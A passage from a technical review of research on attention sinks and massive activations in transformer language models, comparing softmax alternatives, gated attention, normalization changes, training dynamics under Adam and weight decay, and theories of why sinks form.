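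Setting $\gamma=-0.003$ also failed, with a largest activation of 688. The length of the training texts may explain why this value failed and $\gamma=-0.03$ worked. The texts had up to 128 tokens, and at that length a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a weight of 1/128, or 0.78 percent. With $\gamma=-0.03$, every weight below 2.9 percent becomes zero, so this head outputs exactly zero. With $\gamma=-0.003$, the cutoff is 0.3 percent, and the head keeps about 62 percent of its attention. If this is right, clipping worked because it let a head output zero by spreading its attention evenly, and the right $\gamma$ depends on the length of the text.

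### Adding one to the denominator

A simpler change, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues credit to a 2023 blog post by Evan Miller as well as to Kaul and colleagues, adds 1 to the denominator of softmax:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If a head attends over four tokens, each with a score of −5, standard softmax gives each token 25 percent of the attention. The exponential of each score is about 0.0067, and the four sum to 0.027. Adding 1 to the denominator reduces the total attention to 0.027/1.027, or about 2.6 percent, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

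How low the total attention falls depends on the length of the text, because the 1 added to the softmax denominator acts like a token with a fixed score of 0. With 4,000 tokens that each score −5, the exponentials sum to about 27 and the total attention is 96 percent. To bring it down to 1 percent, every score would have to be about −12.9. Similarly, an ordinary sink token has to score about 12.9 above the other tokens to take 99 percent of the attention at that length. The new formula therefore still requires a large gap in scores, although it no longer requires a particular sink token.

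Kaul and colleagues trained two small GPT-2 models that differed only in this formula. The first token's share of all attention was 46 percent with standard softmax and 4 percent with the added 1. It was the most attended token for 53 percent of all pairs of query and head in the first model, and for 2 percent in the second. The models trained equally well. (The paper's headline figures, a drop from 65 to 3.3 percent, come from combining this change with a new optimizer.)

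This result is hard to reconcile with that of Xiao and colleagues, who trained a model with the same formula and saw its perplexity rise to 29,214 when they dropped the first four tokens from its cache. A low average could hide a few heads that depend heavily on the first token, and only removing the token would reveal them. Gu and colleagues found that changing the normalization could weaken the sink but not prevent it, while dropping the normalization prevented it.

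Adding 1 to the softmax denominator did not remove the outliers in the residual stream. Kaul and colleagues measured these outliers by kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and rises when a few values are extreme. They attribute the outliers to Adam, the optimizer used for most language models, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Kurtosis was 140 in GPT-2 models trained with Adam and about 3 in those trained with plain gradient descent. Plain gradient descent also gave the worst perplexity, so those models may have lacked outliers because they learned less. But the group's OrthoAdam optimizer, which runs Adam on rotated gradients, removed the outliers without a loss in performance.

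Kaul and colleagues' results are limited evidence about massive activations, for two reasons. First, the outliers they describe occur in fixed channels at all token positions and resemble the outlier features that Dettmers and colleagues found more than they resemble massive activations, although the most extreme ones were at the first token. Second, kurtosis depends on the choice of channels. Rotating a vector can spread one huge entry over many channels without changing the vector's length, so a token could still be high-norm in a model whose kurtosis is 3.

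### Replacing softmax before or after training

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) proposed softpick, a rectified softmax whose attention weights need not sum to one. Kim, Shin and Park (2026) used it in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* to ask whether an alternative to softmax works by changing how a model computes attention weights or by changing what the model learns.

The first experiment replaced softmax with Softpick in the layers of a trained 1-billion-parameter Qwen model that had sinks, keeping the model's scores and values. The concentration of attention on the most attended tokens fell by only 1.7 percent. In these layers, the first token had the highest score for 79 to 94 percent of queries, and Softpick still gave it the most weight.

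In a comparison of two models with 340 million parameters, the most attended tokens received 24 times less attention in the model trained with Softpick than in the one trained with softmax. In the Softpick model, the first token had the highest score for fewer than 1 percent of queries. The effect came almost entirely from training with Softpick. Training with softmax raised the first token's score, and removing softmax afterward did not lower it.

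### Attention with a gate

Gated attention leaves softmax alone and multiplies the head's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1. For a token with input $x_i$ and head output $o_i$, the gated output is

$$\tilde o_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(x_i W_g)\odot o_i$$

With a gate on its output, a head can add nothing regardless of where it attends. Bondarenko and colleagues had already tried such a gate in 2023, with one factor per head and token, computed from that head's slice of the input. It added less than 0.009 percent to BERT's parameter count, and they report that it greatly reduced the outliers.

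*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a separate gating factor for each channel of each head. Kim and colleagues report that this reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent and made training more stable. Qiu and colleagues attribute the effect to sparsity, meaning that the gate removes whatever is irrelevant to the current token.

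Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran the largest set of retraining experiments on this subject, including tests of which properties of the gate matter. They trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then retrained it many times, changing one thing each time. The table shows some of these runs, where peak activation is the largest value in the residual stream.

| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Peak activation |
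|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One gate for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Gate per channel, same for every input | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
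| Head dimension 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss only on positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

A gate largely prevents sinks only if it depends on the token's current state and can differ between heads. A constant gate hardly changes the sink ratio, and neither does one computed from the token's position (41.1 percent). A gate computed from the token's original embedding lowers the ratio only to 31.1 percent, presumably because the embedding doesn't reflect the context. This is what one would expect if sinks allow each head to contribute to some tokens and not others. Sun, Canziani and colleagues accordingly describe sinks as an implicit gate that the model stops using once it has an explicit one.

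For comparison, halving the learning rate lowered the sink ratio from 46.0 to 31.8 percent, and doubling the number of training tokens raised it to 63.3 percent and halved the peak activation. A difference of a few points, such as the one between 46.0 and 42.2 percent, could therefore mean very little. A drop to 4.5 percent at equal perplexity is far larger than any change from these ordinary training settings.

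### Sinks without massive activations

Massive activations can build up in a pre-norm model because nothing limits what a block adds to the residual stream. The extra normalization in the second row of the table rescales each block's output to length $\sqrt{4096}=64$, so, ignoring learned scale factors, no block can add more than 64 to any channel. A value of 520 would then require about eight blocks to put nearly all their output into the same channel, or scale factors well above 1. With this normalization, the peak activation fell by 86 percent, but the sink ratio hardly changed.

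DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a bounded function applied to each channel separately. A huge value in one channel therefore cannot shrink the others, and a massive activation no longer gives its token a nearly constant, sparse input. In the model trained with it, the peak activation was 153, while the sink ratio rose to 61.0 percent. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that the model still used the first token as its sink through another mechanism, which they did not identify.

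The clearest case is the model that normalizes its inputs only for queries and keys. Its peak activation is 92, below the 100 that Sun, Chen and colleagues require for a massive activation, yet 42.0 percent of its heads have a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations exist mainly to influence queries and keys. But this model might also lack massive activations because they would make the sink's contribution hard to suppress. Its values come from the unnormalized stream, so a channel with an entry in the thousands could give the sink a very large value vector.

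These experiments show that massive activations are not necessary for sinks in general, though a standard pre-norm model may still depend on them.

### Massive activations without sinks

Training only on predictions made with long contexts can reduce attention sinks without removing massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared a baseline trained on predictions at all positions up to 4,096 with models trained only on predictions at positions that had a minimum number of earlier tokens. With a minimum of about a thousand, the sink ratio fell to 13.0 percent and the peak activation rose tenfold to 38,470. With a minimum of 2,048, the sink ratio was 1.2 percent and the peak activation was still 7,193.

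They conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction. A head that should use only nearby words can put the rest of its attention on the first token and so ignore distant words. Shortening the maximum length had little effect on the ratio, which was 42.1 percent for a model trained on positions 1 to 256. Including short contexts in training therefore seems to matter more than excluding long ones.

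The sinks may instead have moved to later tokens, which the standard sink ratio would miss because it counts only attention to the first token. In the prefix experiment by Gu and colleagues, a sink formed on any one of several opening tokens that the model did not have to predict. The restricted models have about one or two thousand such tokens, though their mask is still causal. The low ratio is also ambiguous if the test texts were short, because these models were not trained to predict tokens at any position in a 64-token text.

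The small-head experiments also show, with less extreme results, that a model can have clear massive activations and few first-token sinks. With 512 heads of dimension 8, which keeps the total width of the attention block the same as in the baseline, the sink ratio was 11.0 percent and the peak activation was 1,205. The evidence for this is still weaker than the evidence that sinks can occur without massive activations, where the low peak values leave less room for another explanation.

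### Head size and the feed-forward block

The sink ratio rises steadily with head dimension. With 32 heads, it was 4.1 percent at dimension 8, 27.9 percent at dimension 32 and 46.0 percent at dimension 128. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute this to the extra room a larger space leaves for separating the sink's key from the other keys.

The range of possible scores may also contribute. If query and key entries have typical size $c$, their largest possible dot product is about $d_{\text{head}}\,c^2$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ gives a maximum score of $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\,c^2$, which is four times smaller at head dimension 8 than at 128. A small head would then need larger entries to give a sink the same lead over other tokens. Both explanations predict the trend, so the table is not enough to tell them apart.

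Small heads also make the model worse, with a perplexity of 11.3 instead of 10.1. Poor performance alone does not prevent sinks, although the runs with low learning rates suggest that weak models have fewer of them. A model with a single linear layer in place of each feed-forward block had a perplexity of 12.5 and still had a sink ratio of 58.9 percent.

That model also helps to test the explanation that a quadratic amplifier produces massive activations. A linear layer cannot square its input, yet the peak activation was still 688, and it was 637 in a model with only attention blocks. In both models the large values built up gradually over several layers. The older two-layer feed-forward block with the GeLU function, which doesn't multiply two projections of the input, produced a peak of 3,369, close to the baseline. The amplifier in Llama 2 7B is therefore one efficient way to produce massive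 activations, but they can also develop without it.

### Does a gate remove sinks or weaken them?

Qiu and colleagues describe their gated models as free of sinks, but Kim and colleagues found that a gate usually weakens a sink and leaves it in the same place. They compared models trained with and without a gate for each channel. In a text, they replaced one token with the end-of-sequence token, which marks the boundary between documents, and measured the average attention it received from all tokens that could attend to it.

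| Token measured | Strongest sink, no gate | Strongest sink, gate | Attention, no gate | Attention, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token, with no end-of-sequence token | 58.3% | 17.4% | 13.0% | 1.5% |
| End-of-sequence token at the start | 93.0% | 70.6% | 20.0% | 3.7% |
| One quarter of the way through | 87.8% | 75.3% | 18.1% | 4.1% |
| Halfway through | 91.1% | 88.5% | 19.9% | 5.5% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 95.3% | 99.0% | 23.7% | 8.6% |

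The first two numeric columns show how often the token was the strongest sink, as a share of cases. The end-of-sequence token received 2.8 to 5.4 times less attention in the gated model but was usually still the strongest sink.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the studies measure sinks. The sink ratio counts a head only if it gives the token more than 30 percent of its attention. If a gate cut every head's attention to the sink by a factor of 2.8, only heads that originally gave it more than 84 percent would still count. With a factor of 5.4, none would. Many heads can therefore still have a weak sink when the sink ratio is near zero. A token can also be the strongest sink with only a few percent of the attention, because that measure is relative.

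The choice of token explains the rest. When the text contained no end-of-sequence token, the gate reduced attention to the first token by a factor of 8.7, close to the factor of 9.7 in the figures from Qiu and colleagues. The first token then received 1.5 percent of attention, barely more than the 1.3 percent or so that even attention would give it in a text of 512 tokens, the length used in most of Kim and colleagues' tests. An ordinary first token therefore almost stops being a sink. The end-of-sequence token is still a sink by the definition used here, because it gets 8.6 percent, while even attention would give a token three quarters of the way through such a text about 0.2 percent.

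A gated model may keep this sink because the end-of-sequence token separates unrelated documents, and attending to it could help a head locate the start of the current document. The test does not measure whether the attention carries this information.

### What the gate does to a head's output

Attention weights say little about a sink's effect in a gated model, because the gate acts after the head has combined the values. Kim and colleagues therefore also studied the outputs themselves. Let $O = AV$ hold a head's output for every token. The matrix $C = OO^\top/d_{\text{head}}$ then records how similar the outputs are at each pair of tokens. If all value vectors had the same length and pointed in unrelated directions, its expected value would be

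$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \sigma^2\sum_j a_j a_j^\top$$

where $a_j$ is the column of attention weights that token $j$ receives and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of a value's entries. A sink has a column of large weights, so it contributes one dominant pattern, in which many tokens receive much the same update. Kim and colleagues call this a spectral spike. After the gate, the strongest pattern in the outputs matched the sink columns less closely in their Qwen model.

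A control experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how real value vectors violate the assumption. When they shuffled the values among the tokens but kept the attention weights, the match with the sink columns rose from 0.062 to 0.196 in the ungated model, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They conclude that the pattern does not need a special value at the sink. An unusually small value at the sink could also explain the rise, since shuffling would usually replace it with one of normal size. This explanation would fit the no-op reading of sinks in language models.

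In the gated Qwen model, the gate shrank all patterns by about the same amount, whether or not they were aligned with the sink. It left 4.7 percent of the squared size of the most closely aligned patterns and 4.4 percent of the least aligned. A difference appeared only after Kim and colleagues standardized each channel, when the most aligned patterns kept 74.0 percent and the least aligned kept 94.5 percent. So the gate mainly lets heads produce small outputs, as its designers intended, and its specific effect on sinks is on the relative pattern across tokens.

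### What the changes cost

None of the successful alternatives makes next-token prediction much worse. In the experiments on 7-billion-parameter models, perplexity stayed between 9.8 and 10.2 for all the altered normalizations and gates. Kim and colleagues trained 410-million-parameter models with and without a gate, and shrank the gated model's feed-forward blocks to offset the gate's extra parameters. The gated model had a lower perplexity on Wikipedia text (28.0 against 29.5) and a slightly higher average score on eight benchmarks (46.1 against 45.0). Sinks are therefore not necessary for a model of this size to predict text well.

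Such small differences cannot show which design is better. Sun, Canziani and colleagues give one figure per setting and don't report how much it would vary between training runs. Bondarenko and colleagues do report this variation, and in one setting the largest activation was 715 with a spread of 335. The sigmoid models of Gu and colleagues also gave mixed results, with lower loss than softmax models at 60 million parameters (3.70 against 3.73) but higher loss at 1 billion (3.10 against 3.07). A difference of 0.03 in loss, or about 3 percent in perplexity, could be chance or the first sign of a disadvantage that grows with model size.

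The models were also trained for much less time than released models. The 7-billion-parameter baseline has a sink ratio of 46.0 percent after 100 billion tokens, while Gu and colleagues measured 92.5 percent in the released Llama 2 7B. The ratio was still rising between 100 and 200 billion tokens, so the experiments compare models in which sinks have not fully developed. A change that appears to prevent sinks might only delay them.

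Perplexity could also fail to reflect any benefits of sinks. It averages over all tokens, most of which a model can predict from nearby text, so a problem that affects only rare long-range dependencies would barely change it. Gu and colleagues leave open whether sinks improve performance on downstream tasks.

Kim and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the next token from the vectors in each layer of two Qwen models, one gated and one ungated. In layers 8 to 28, the probes did much worse on the ungated model, sometimes worse than uniform guessing. Most of the gap disappeared when they rescaled each channel to a standard size, and training the probes more slowly and for longer closed most of the rest. The massive activations had made the probes hard to train, but both models contained about the same amount of linearly readable information about the next token.

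## How sinks and massive activations grow during training

By changing one part of a transformer and retraining it, researchers can learn whether sinks and massive activations depend on that part. This doesn't explain why they keep growing during training until a sink takes 99 percent of a head's attention, or an activation is thousands of times the normal size, when less would seem to be enough. To study this growth, researchers follow a model from checkpoint to checkpoint, or analyze one small enough to describe with a few equations.

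### A toy task in which attention is rarely useful

Guo, Pai and colleagues did both in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*. Their toy task, Bigram-Backcopy, generates sequences from a set of 64 characters, with a BOS token at the start. After most characters, the next one is drawn at random from a table of probabilities estimated from Shakespeare, which depend only on the current character. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character copies the one before the trigger. Only the copying requires attention, because a feed-forward block can store the table.

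A transformer with one layer and one head learned this division of labor. The head attended to the preceding character at a trigger and mostly to BOS elsewhere. BOS had the shortest value vector. Removing the head's output made copying worse than chance but left the other predictions intact.

The model had nearly solved the task after 1,000 steps, but the score of BOS kept rising and its value kept shrinking long afterward. The score didn't level off until around 100,000 steps.

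### How a high score and a small value reinforce each other

Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified model. At an ordinary character, the feed-forward block already gives the right probabilities, so the head can only do harm. Let the sink have score $\alpha$ and value $\beta$, and let the $M$ other tokens have score 0 and values that sum to $u$. The head's output is then

$$o = \frac{e^{\alpha}\beta + u}{e^{\alpha}+M}$$

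In this model, the output goes straight into the scores for the next character, so a vector with the same number in every entry has no effect.

Suppose $\beta$ is such a harmless vector. The remaining error comes from $u$ and shrinks roughly as $e^{-\alpha}$. Near the optimum, the excess loss grows with the square of the error, so its slope in $\alpha$ is proportional to $e^{-2\alpha}$, and gradient descent gives

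$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = c\,e^{-2\alpha} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha \approx \tfrac12 \ln t + \text{constant}$$

The score never stops rising, but it rises ever more slowly. Training ten times as long adds only about 1.15.

If $\alpha$ is instead large, the output is almost equal to $\beta$, so training removes any part of $\beta$ that changes the prediction. If $\beta$ starts as a random vector, only its average remains, repeated in every entry. With 64 characters, the resulting vector is about eight times shorter than the original. A high score therefore moves the sink's value toward one that doesn't change the prediction, which makes it useful to raise the score further.

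The loop depends on softmax. When Guo and colleagues replaced it with ReLU, which can set a weight to zero directly, neither the sink nor the small value formed. The model still reached the best possible loss after about 200 steps.

The proof behind this account holds either the score or the value fixed while the other changes. If both can change, many endpoints are equally good, including some with a low score where $\beta$ cancels $u$. Trained models still end up with a high score, probably because no fixed $\beta$ can cancel $u$, which varies from text to text. The proof excludes this variation by assuming that every text contains the same mix of characters.

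### The same pattern in large language models

Guo and colleagues looked for the same trends in checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model, over 449,000 training steps. In layer 24, the attention on the first token and the periods quickly rose above 90 percent. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the first token's lead in score grew roughly logarithmically while the values of the sink tokens shrank. These trends match the toy model, but they come from one layer and one prompt of two short sentences.

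One head in Llama 2 7B is idle only on some kinds of text. It attends to the first token on Wikipedia articles but not on computer code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero greatly increased the loss on code but hardly affected the loss on Wikipedia. A head that forms a sink on one kind of text can therefore still be useful on another.

### Why the sink token's vector becomes so long

The reinforcement loop explains high scores and small values, but not massive activations. In the toy task, massive activations appeared only in models with three or more layers. The length of BOS's vector grew linearly during training with the Adam optimizer. With plain gradient descent, the vector stayed short, although the sinks remained. In OLMo, the length of the first token's vector also grew linearly throughout training.

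Guo and colleagues suggest a mechanism, which they present as tentative. Write the sink token's vector as $m\eta+\varepsilon$, where $\eta$ is the direction that attracts attention, $\varepsilon$ is everything else, and both have length 1 and a cosine of $\rho$. After normalization, the part along $\eta$ and its slope in $m$ are

$$f(m)=\frac{m+\rho}{\sqrt{m^2+2\rho m+1}}, \qquad f'(m)=\frac{1-\rho^2}{(m^2+2\rho m+1)^{3/2}}\approx\frac{1-\rho^2}{m^3}$$

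A larger $m$ always makes the sink slightly stronger, but the gain soon becomes negligible. Between $m=10$ and $m=100$, the slope falls by a factor of about 1,000. Plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to the slope, so growth nearly stops. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a tiny gradient that always points the same way still produces a full-sized step. The activation can therefore keep growing long after further growth has almost no effect on the sink. This fits the link between Adam and outliers that Kaul and colleagues reported.

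### Gradients that collect at the sink

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, explain massive activations by their effect on training itself. During training, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal L$ flows backward through the same attention weights that carry values forward. If $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$, the gradient at the value of token $s$ is

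$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L=\sum_{t\ge s}A_{t,s}\,g_t$$

If 2,048 tokens each put 99 percent of their attention on the first token, that token receives nearly all of their gradients. Any component these gradients share adds up to about 2,000 times its size in a single gradient, while unrelated components of the same size add up to only about 45 times that size.

Chen and colleagues call a token where gradients concentrate like this a "gradient sink". They measured gradients at the normalized input of each attention block, in models they trained with up to 1 billion parameters and in four released models with 7 to 9 billion. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. Most of the excess came through the values and some through the keys. The first token's query gets no gradient because that token can attend only to itself.

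Normalization weakens these gradients before they reach earlier layers. For $y=\sqrt d\,x/\lVert x\rVert$,

$$\nabla_x\mathcal L=\frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(I-\frac{xx^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right)\nabla_y\mathcal L \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lVert\nabla_x\mathcal L\rVert\le\frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert x\rVert}\,\lVert\nabla_y\mathcal L\rVert$$

so doubling the length of a token's vector halves the largest gradient that can pass. The same factor limits how far a block can rotate a massive token's vector. In the earlier example it was 0.0286, small enough to offset much of the measured concentration.

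Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations regulate gradients. The inequality proves that a long vector has this effect, but not that training lengthens the vector for this reason, because gradient descent lowers the loss, and a smaller gradient at one token does not by itself lower the loss.

### Weakening the gradients in another way

If massive activations form in response to these gradients, weakening the gradients by other means should make them smaller. Chen and colleagues tested this with V-scale, which shrinks each value vector according to its length:

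$$\hat v=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+C}\,v$$

The constant $C$ starts at the typical squared length of a value vector and is then learned separately for each head. V-scale affects sinks most because their value vectors are usually short. When a value vector $v$ is a tenth of the typical length, V-scale passes 1 percent of the gradient perpendicular to $v$ and 3 percent of the gradient along it. V-scale does not change the queries or keys, so a head can still form a sink.

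Chen and colleagues trained models of 0.3 and 1 billion parameters, on 21 and 26 billion tokens respectively, with and without V-scale. In the smaller model, V-scale reduced the median gradient ratio from 40.3 to 5.6. At both sizes, the sinks remained with V-scale and were slightly stronger in several layers, but the first token's vector was much shorter. The largest drop was in the output of the feed-forward blocks, which V-scale doesn't modify.

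V-scale also shrinks values in the forward pass, which could itself reduce massive activations. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a 0.3-billion-parameter control that used the original values in the forward pass but applied V-scale's derivative in the backward pass. Massive activations shrank about as much as with full V-scale, and substantial sinks remained.

The control is good evidence that gradients through the values help to build massive activations, but weaker evidence that massive activations exist to regulate those gradients. Guo and colleagues tentatively propose that gradients from later layers directly push the sink token's vector toward a direction that attracts attention and that the value matrices map to nearly zero. Under this mechanism, weakening those gradients would slow the vector's growth even if its length did not help training. The models with extra normalization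 in the previous section also trained well with sinks and much smaller activations, although that normalization changes how gradients flow too.

V-scale did not harm the 1-billion-parameter model's language modeling, with a perplexity on Wikipedia text of 22.83, against 22.84 without it. It also reduced the accuracy lost to compression. Chen and colleagues converted activations to 8-bit numbers, using one fixed scale for all tokens, and tested how often the models retrieved the right item from a text with several similar ones. The conversion lowered accuracy from 65.0 to 2.8 percent in the standard model and from 71.6 to 56.0 percent in the V-scale model.

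### Which channels become massive

The accounts so far explain why a token's vector grows, but not why it grows in particular channels. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) found that the choice of channels is largely chance. They trained models of 51, 203 and 380 million parameters and analyzed checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In three versions of Pythia-410M trained with different random seeds, the three largest channels at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in one, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. The well-known channels of released models, such as 1415 and 2533 in Llama 2 7B, were therefore probably also set by chance during training.

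The channels that rank highest at the end of training emerge early. In Pythia-410M, the final top three already held the first three ranks after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. In the 51-million-parameter model, the top channel changed from 221 to 308 and then to 207, which stayed on top from about step 5,000.

The gap between the largest channels and the rest takes much longer to develop. In Pythia-410M, the top three channels' share of the token's squared length rose from 55 to 99 percent between steps 16,000 and 143,000, while middle-ranked channels shrank one after another. The surviving channels gained about 2.9 times as much as the others lost, so they did not simply absorb that loss. McClendon and colleagues could not determine why some large channels survive and others collapse.

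The surviving channels can partly replace one another. At step 16,000, removing any one of the top three lowered the average attention on the first token by at most 0.015. Removing all three together lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

McClendon and colleagues also tested the gradient formula by removing large channels one at a time from the 51-million-parameter model. Whichever channel they removed, the sink token's gradient multiplied by its root-mean-square activation stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. This supports the inverse relation between gradient and length, and shows that it depends on the whole vector rather than on one channel. Removing the largest channel changed the root mean square by only about 5 percent. But that model has no massive activations by the usual definition. In the layer where they followed its largest channel most closely, that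 channel reached only about 400 times the median, and many others were nearly as large.

### Does weight decay drive the growth or stop it?

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Two studies of massive activations seem to conflict on its effect, but they measured different things. The subtitle of *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* includes the phrase "weight-decay-driven growth", while in an ablation by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the largest activation was about three times higher without weight decay.

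| Study | Comparison | Quantity | With decay | Without decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Canziani and colleagues | 7-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens | Largest activation after training | 3,818 | 12,275 |
| McClendon and colleagues | 51-million-parameter model continued from near its peak, at a constant learning rate | Median activation | Fell 11% | Kept rising |
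| McClendon and colleagues | Runs of the same model with different amounts of decay | Peak of the largest channel | Lower with more decay | No peak observed |

All three comparisons point the same way. Despite the subtitle, the experiments by McClendon and colleagues indicate that weight decay ends the growth, and that Adam's updates drive it. Before the peak, their measurements fit a push on the largest channel's weights that weakens as the channel's size $m$ increases. With decay strength $\lambda$ and a constant $c$,

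$$\frac{dm}{dt}\propto\frac{c}{m}-\lambda m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m_{\text{peak}}=\sqrt{c/\lambda}$$

Four times as much weight decay should therefore halve the peak, and the measured peaks closely match this prediction. Without decay, the formula has no peak, so the final size depends on how long training lasts. In Pythia-410M, the raw gradients supporting the large channels were about a hundred times too weak to offset weight decay, and only Adam's rescaling made them strong enough.

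The causal evidence is stronger for the model's overall scale than for the massive activation itself. In the continued run at a constant learning rate, the median fell, but the largest channel only leveled off. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report only the largest value, so some of the increase they found may come from larger activations overall. The larger value did not strengthen the sinks, as the sink ratio was 33.8 percent without decay and 46.0 percent with it. Perplexity was slightly worse without decay (10.4 against 10.1).

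The balance also does not explain what happens after the peak. In the 51-million-parameter model, the norm of the weights that write to the largest channel rose from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation declined, so shrinking weights did not cause the decline. McClendon and colleagues do not know what did. It is also unclear whether larger models reach such a peak, since the first token's vector in OLMo-7B was still growing at the last checkpoint.

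## Theories of why sinks exist and what they do

The training studies explain how a sink grows once a head benefits from being idle, but not why so many heads benefit. In Llama 3.1 405B, 78 percent of heads have a sink on the BOS token even with the threshold for counting a sink raised from 0.3 to 0.8. Some proposed explanations hold that a sink is helpful, while others make the stronger claim that a softmax model needs one.

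### How a sink slows mixing

An attention head outputs an average of the values of many tokens, and repeated averaging makes tokens more alike. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) compares this to stirring different paints together, which first form swirls and eventually become a single color. In the extreme case, called rank collapse, every token's vector lies close to the average of all of them, so the tokens are nearly indistinguishable. Residual connections slow the process because they add the average to each token's own vector instead of replacing it.

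In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that sinks slow it further. They ask how much token $j$'s vector after $L$ layers changes when the input vector of token $i$ changes slightly, and derive an upper limit:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\|\le C^L\sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i},\qquad \bar\alpha_{ab}=\sum_h\alpha^{(h)}_{ab}+\frac{\delta_{ab}}{H}$$

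A path consists of one token per layer, and its weight is the product of the attention weights along it, summed over the $H$ heads. The term $\delta_{ab}$ accounts for the residual connection and is 1 if $a$ and $b$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. $C$ is the largest factor by which any layer can magnify a change.

Because of the causal mask, the first token cannot attend to token $i$, so no path from $i$ runs through the first token. Attention to the sink therefore reduces the weight on the paths that carry the change. If each layer has one head and every ordinary token puts a share $s$ of its attention on the sink, the weights of all paths from ordinary tokens to a given token sum to $(2-s)^L$ over $L$ layers. For 32 layers, this is about 4.3 billion with no sink and 1.4 with $s=0.99$. These figures are limits, not estimates. The formula also leaves out normalization and treats the attention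 weights as fixed, although changing a token can change where other tokens attend.

Barbero and colleagues tested the idea in Gemma 7B by changing one word of a prompt, for example from "greatest" to "best". When they removed BOS, the change spread much further through the other tokens and the attention maps became smoother. They also describe a first-layer head that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. In this head, BOS has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest, so the head adds very little when it attends to BOS.

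*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano et al., 2026) reports a matching pattern across depth and divides a model's layers into phases of mixing, compression and refinement. Its mixing score, which is high when attention is spread out, drops from 0.70–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers. The score would also drop if tokens attended only to themselves or their neighbors, so the drop is not specific to sinks.

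### Depth, context length and the BOS token

The upper limit grows with the number of layers, heads and tokens, so Barbero and colleagues expect more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The Llama 3.1 family fits the first prediction. With a threshold of 0.8, the sink ratio is 46.0 percent in the 8B model (32 layers), 73.5 percent in the 70B model (80 layers) and 78.3 percent in the 405B model (126 layers). These figures are shares of heads, although the paper's introduction describes almost 80 percent as the share of attention on BOS. The models differ in more than depth, however. The largest has sixteen times as many heads as the smallest, and perhaps more of them are specialized and inactive on most text.

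To test the second prediction, Barbero and colleagues trained models of 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at longer lengths, though the validation losses were similar.

The 7-billion-parameter models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not follow this pattern. Their sink ratio hardly changed with the maximum length but fell sharply when training left out short contexts. In one such run, trained only on predictions at positions 2,048 to 6,144, the ratio was 5.8 percent, and perplexity was 10.0, compared with 10.1 for the baseline. Over-mixing should be worst in long contexts, yet this model had few first-token sinks and predicted text as well as the baseline. The count could have missed sinks on later tokens, and the two sets of models differ greatly in size and training.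 The results still conflict, but further experiments could settle the question.

Barbero and colleagues also tested whether BOS itself matters by training 120-million-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, in texts of 2,048 tokens assembled from several documents. In some models, tokens could attend to earlier documents in the same text, and in others only to their own document. The table uses the threshold of 0.3.

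| Attention in training | BOS in training | Test text | Sink ratio | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across documents | None | Without BOS | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| Across documents | Always first in the text | With BOS | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| Across documents | Always first in the text | Without BOS | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Own document only | None | Without BOS | 28.2% | 2.67 |
| Own document only | At the start of each document | With BOS | 83.3% | 2.67 |
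| Own document only | At the start of each document | Without BOS | 50.2% | 2.68 |
| Own document only | Always first in the text | With BOS | 90.6% | 2.67 |
| Own document only | Always first in the text | Without BOS | 0.0% | 7.78 |

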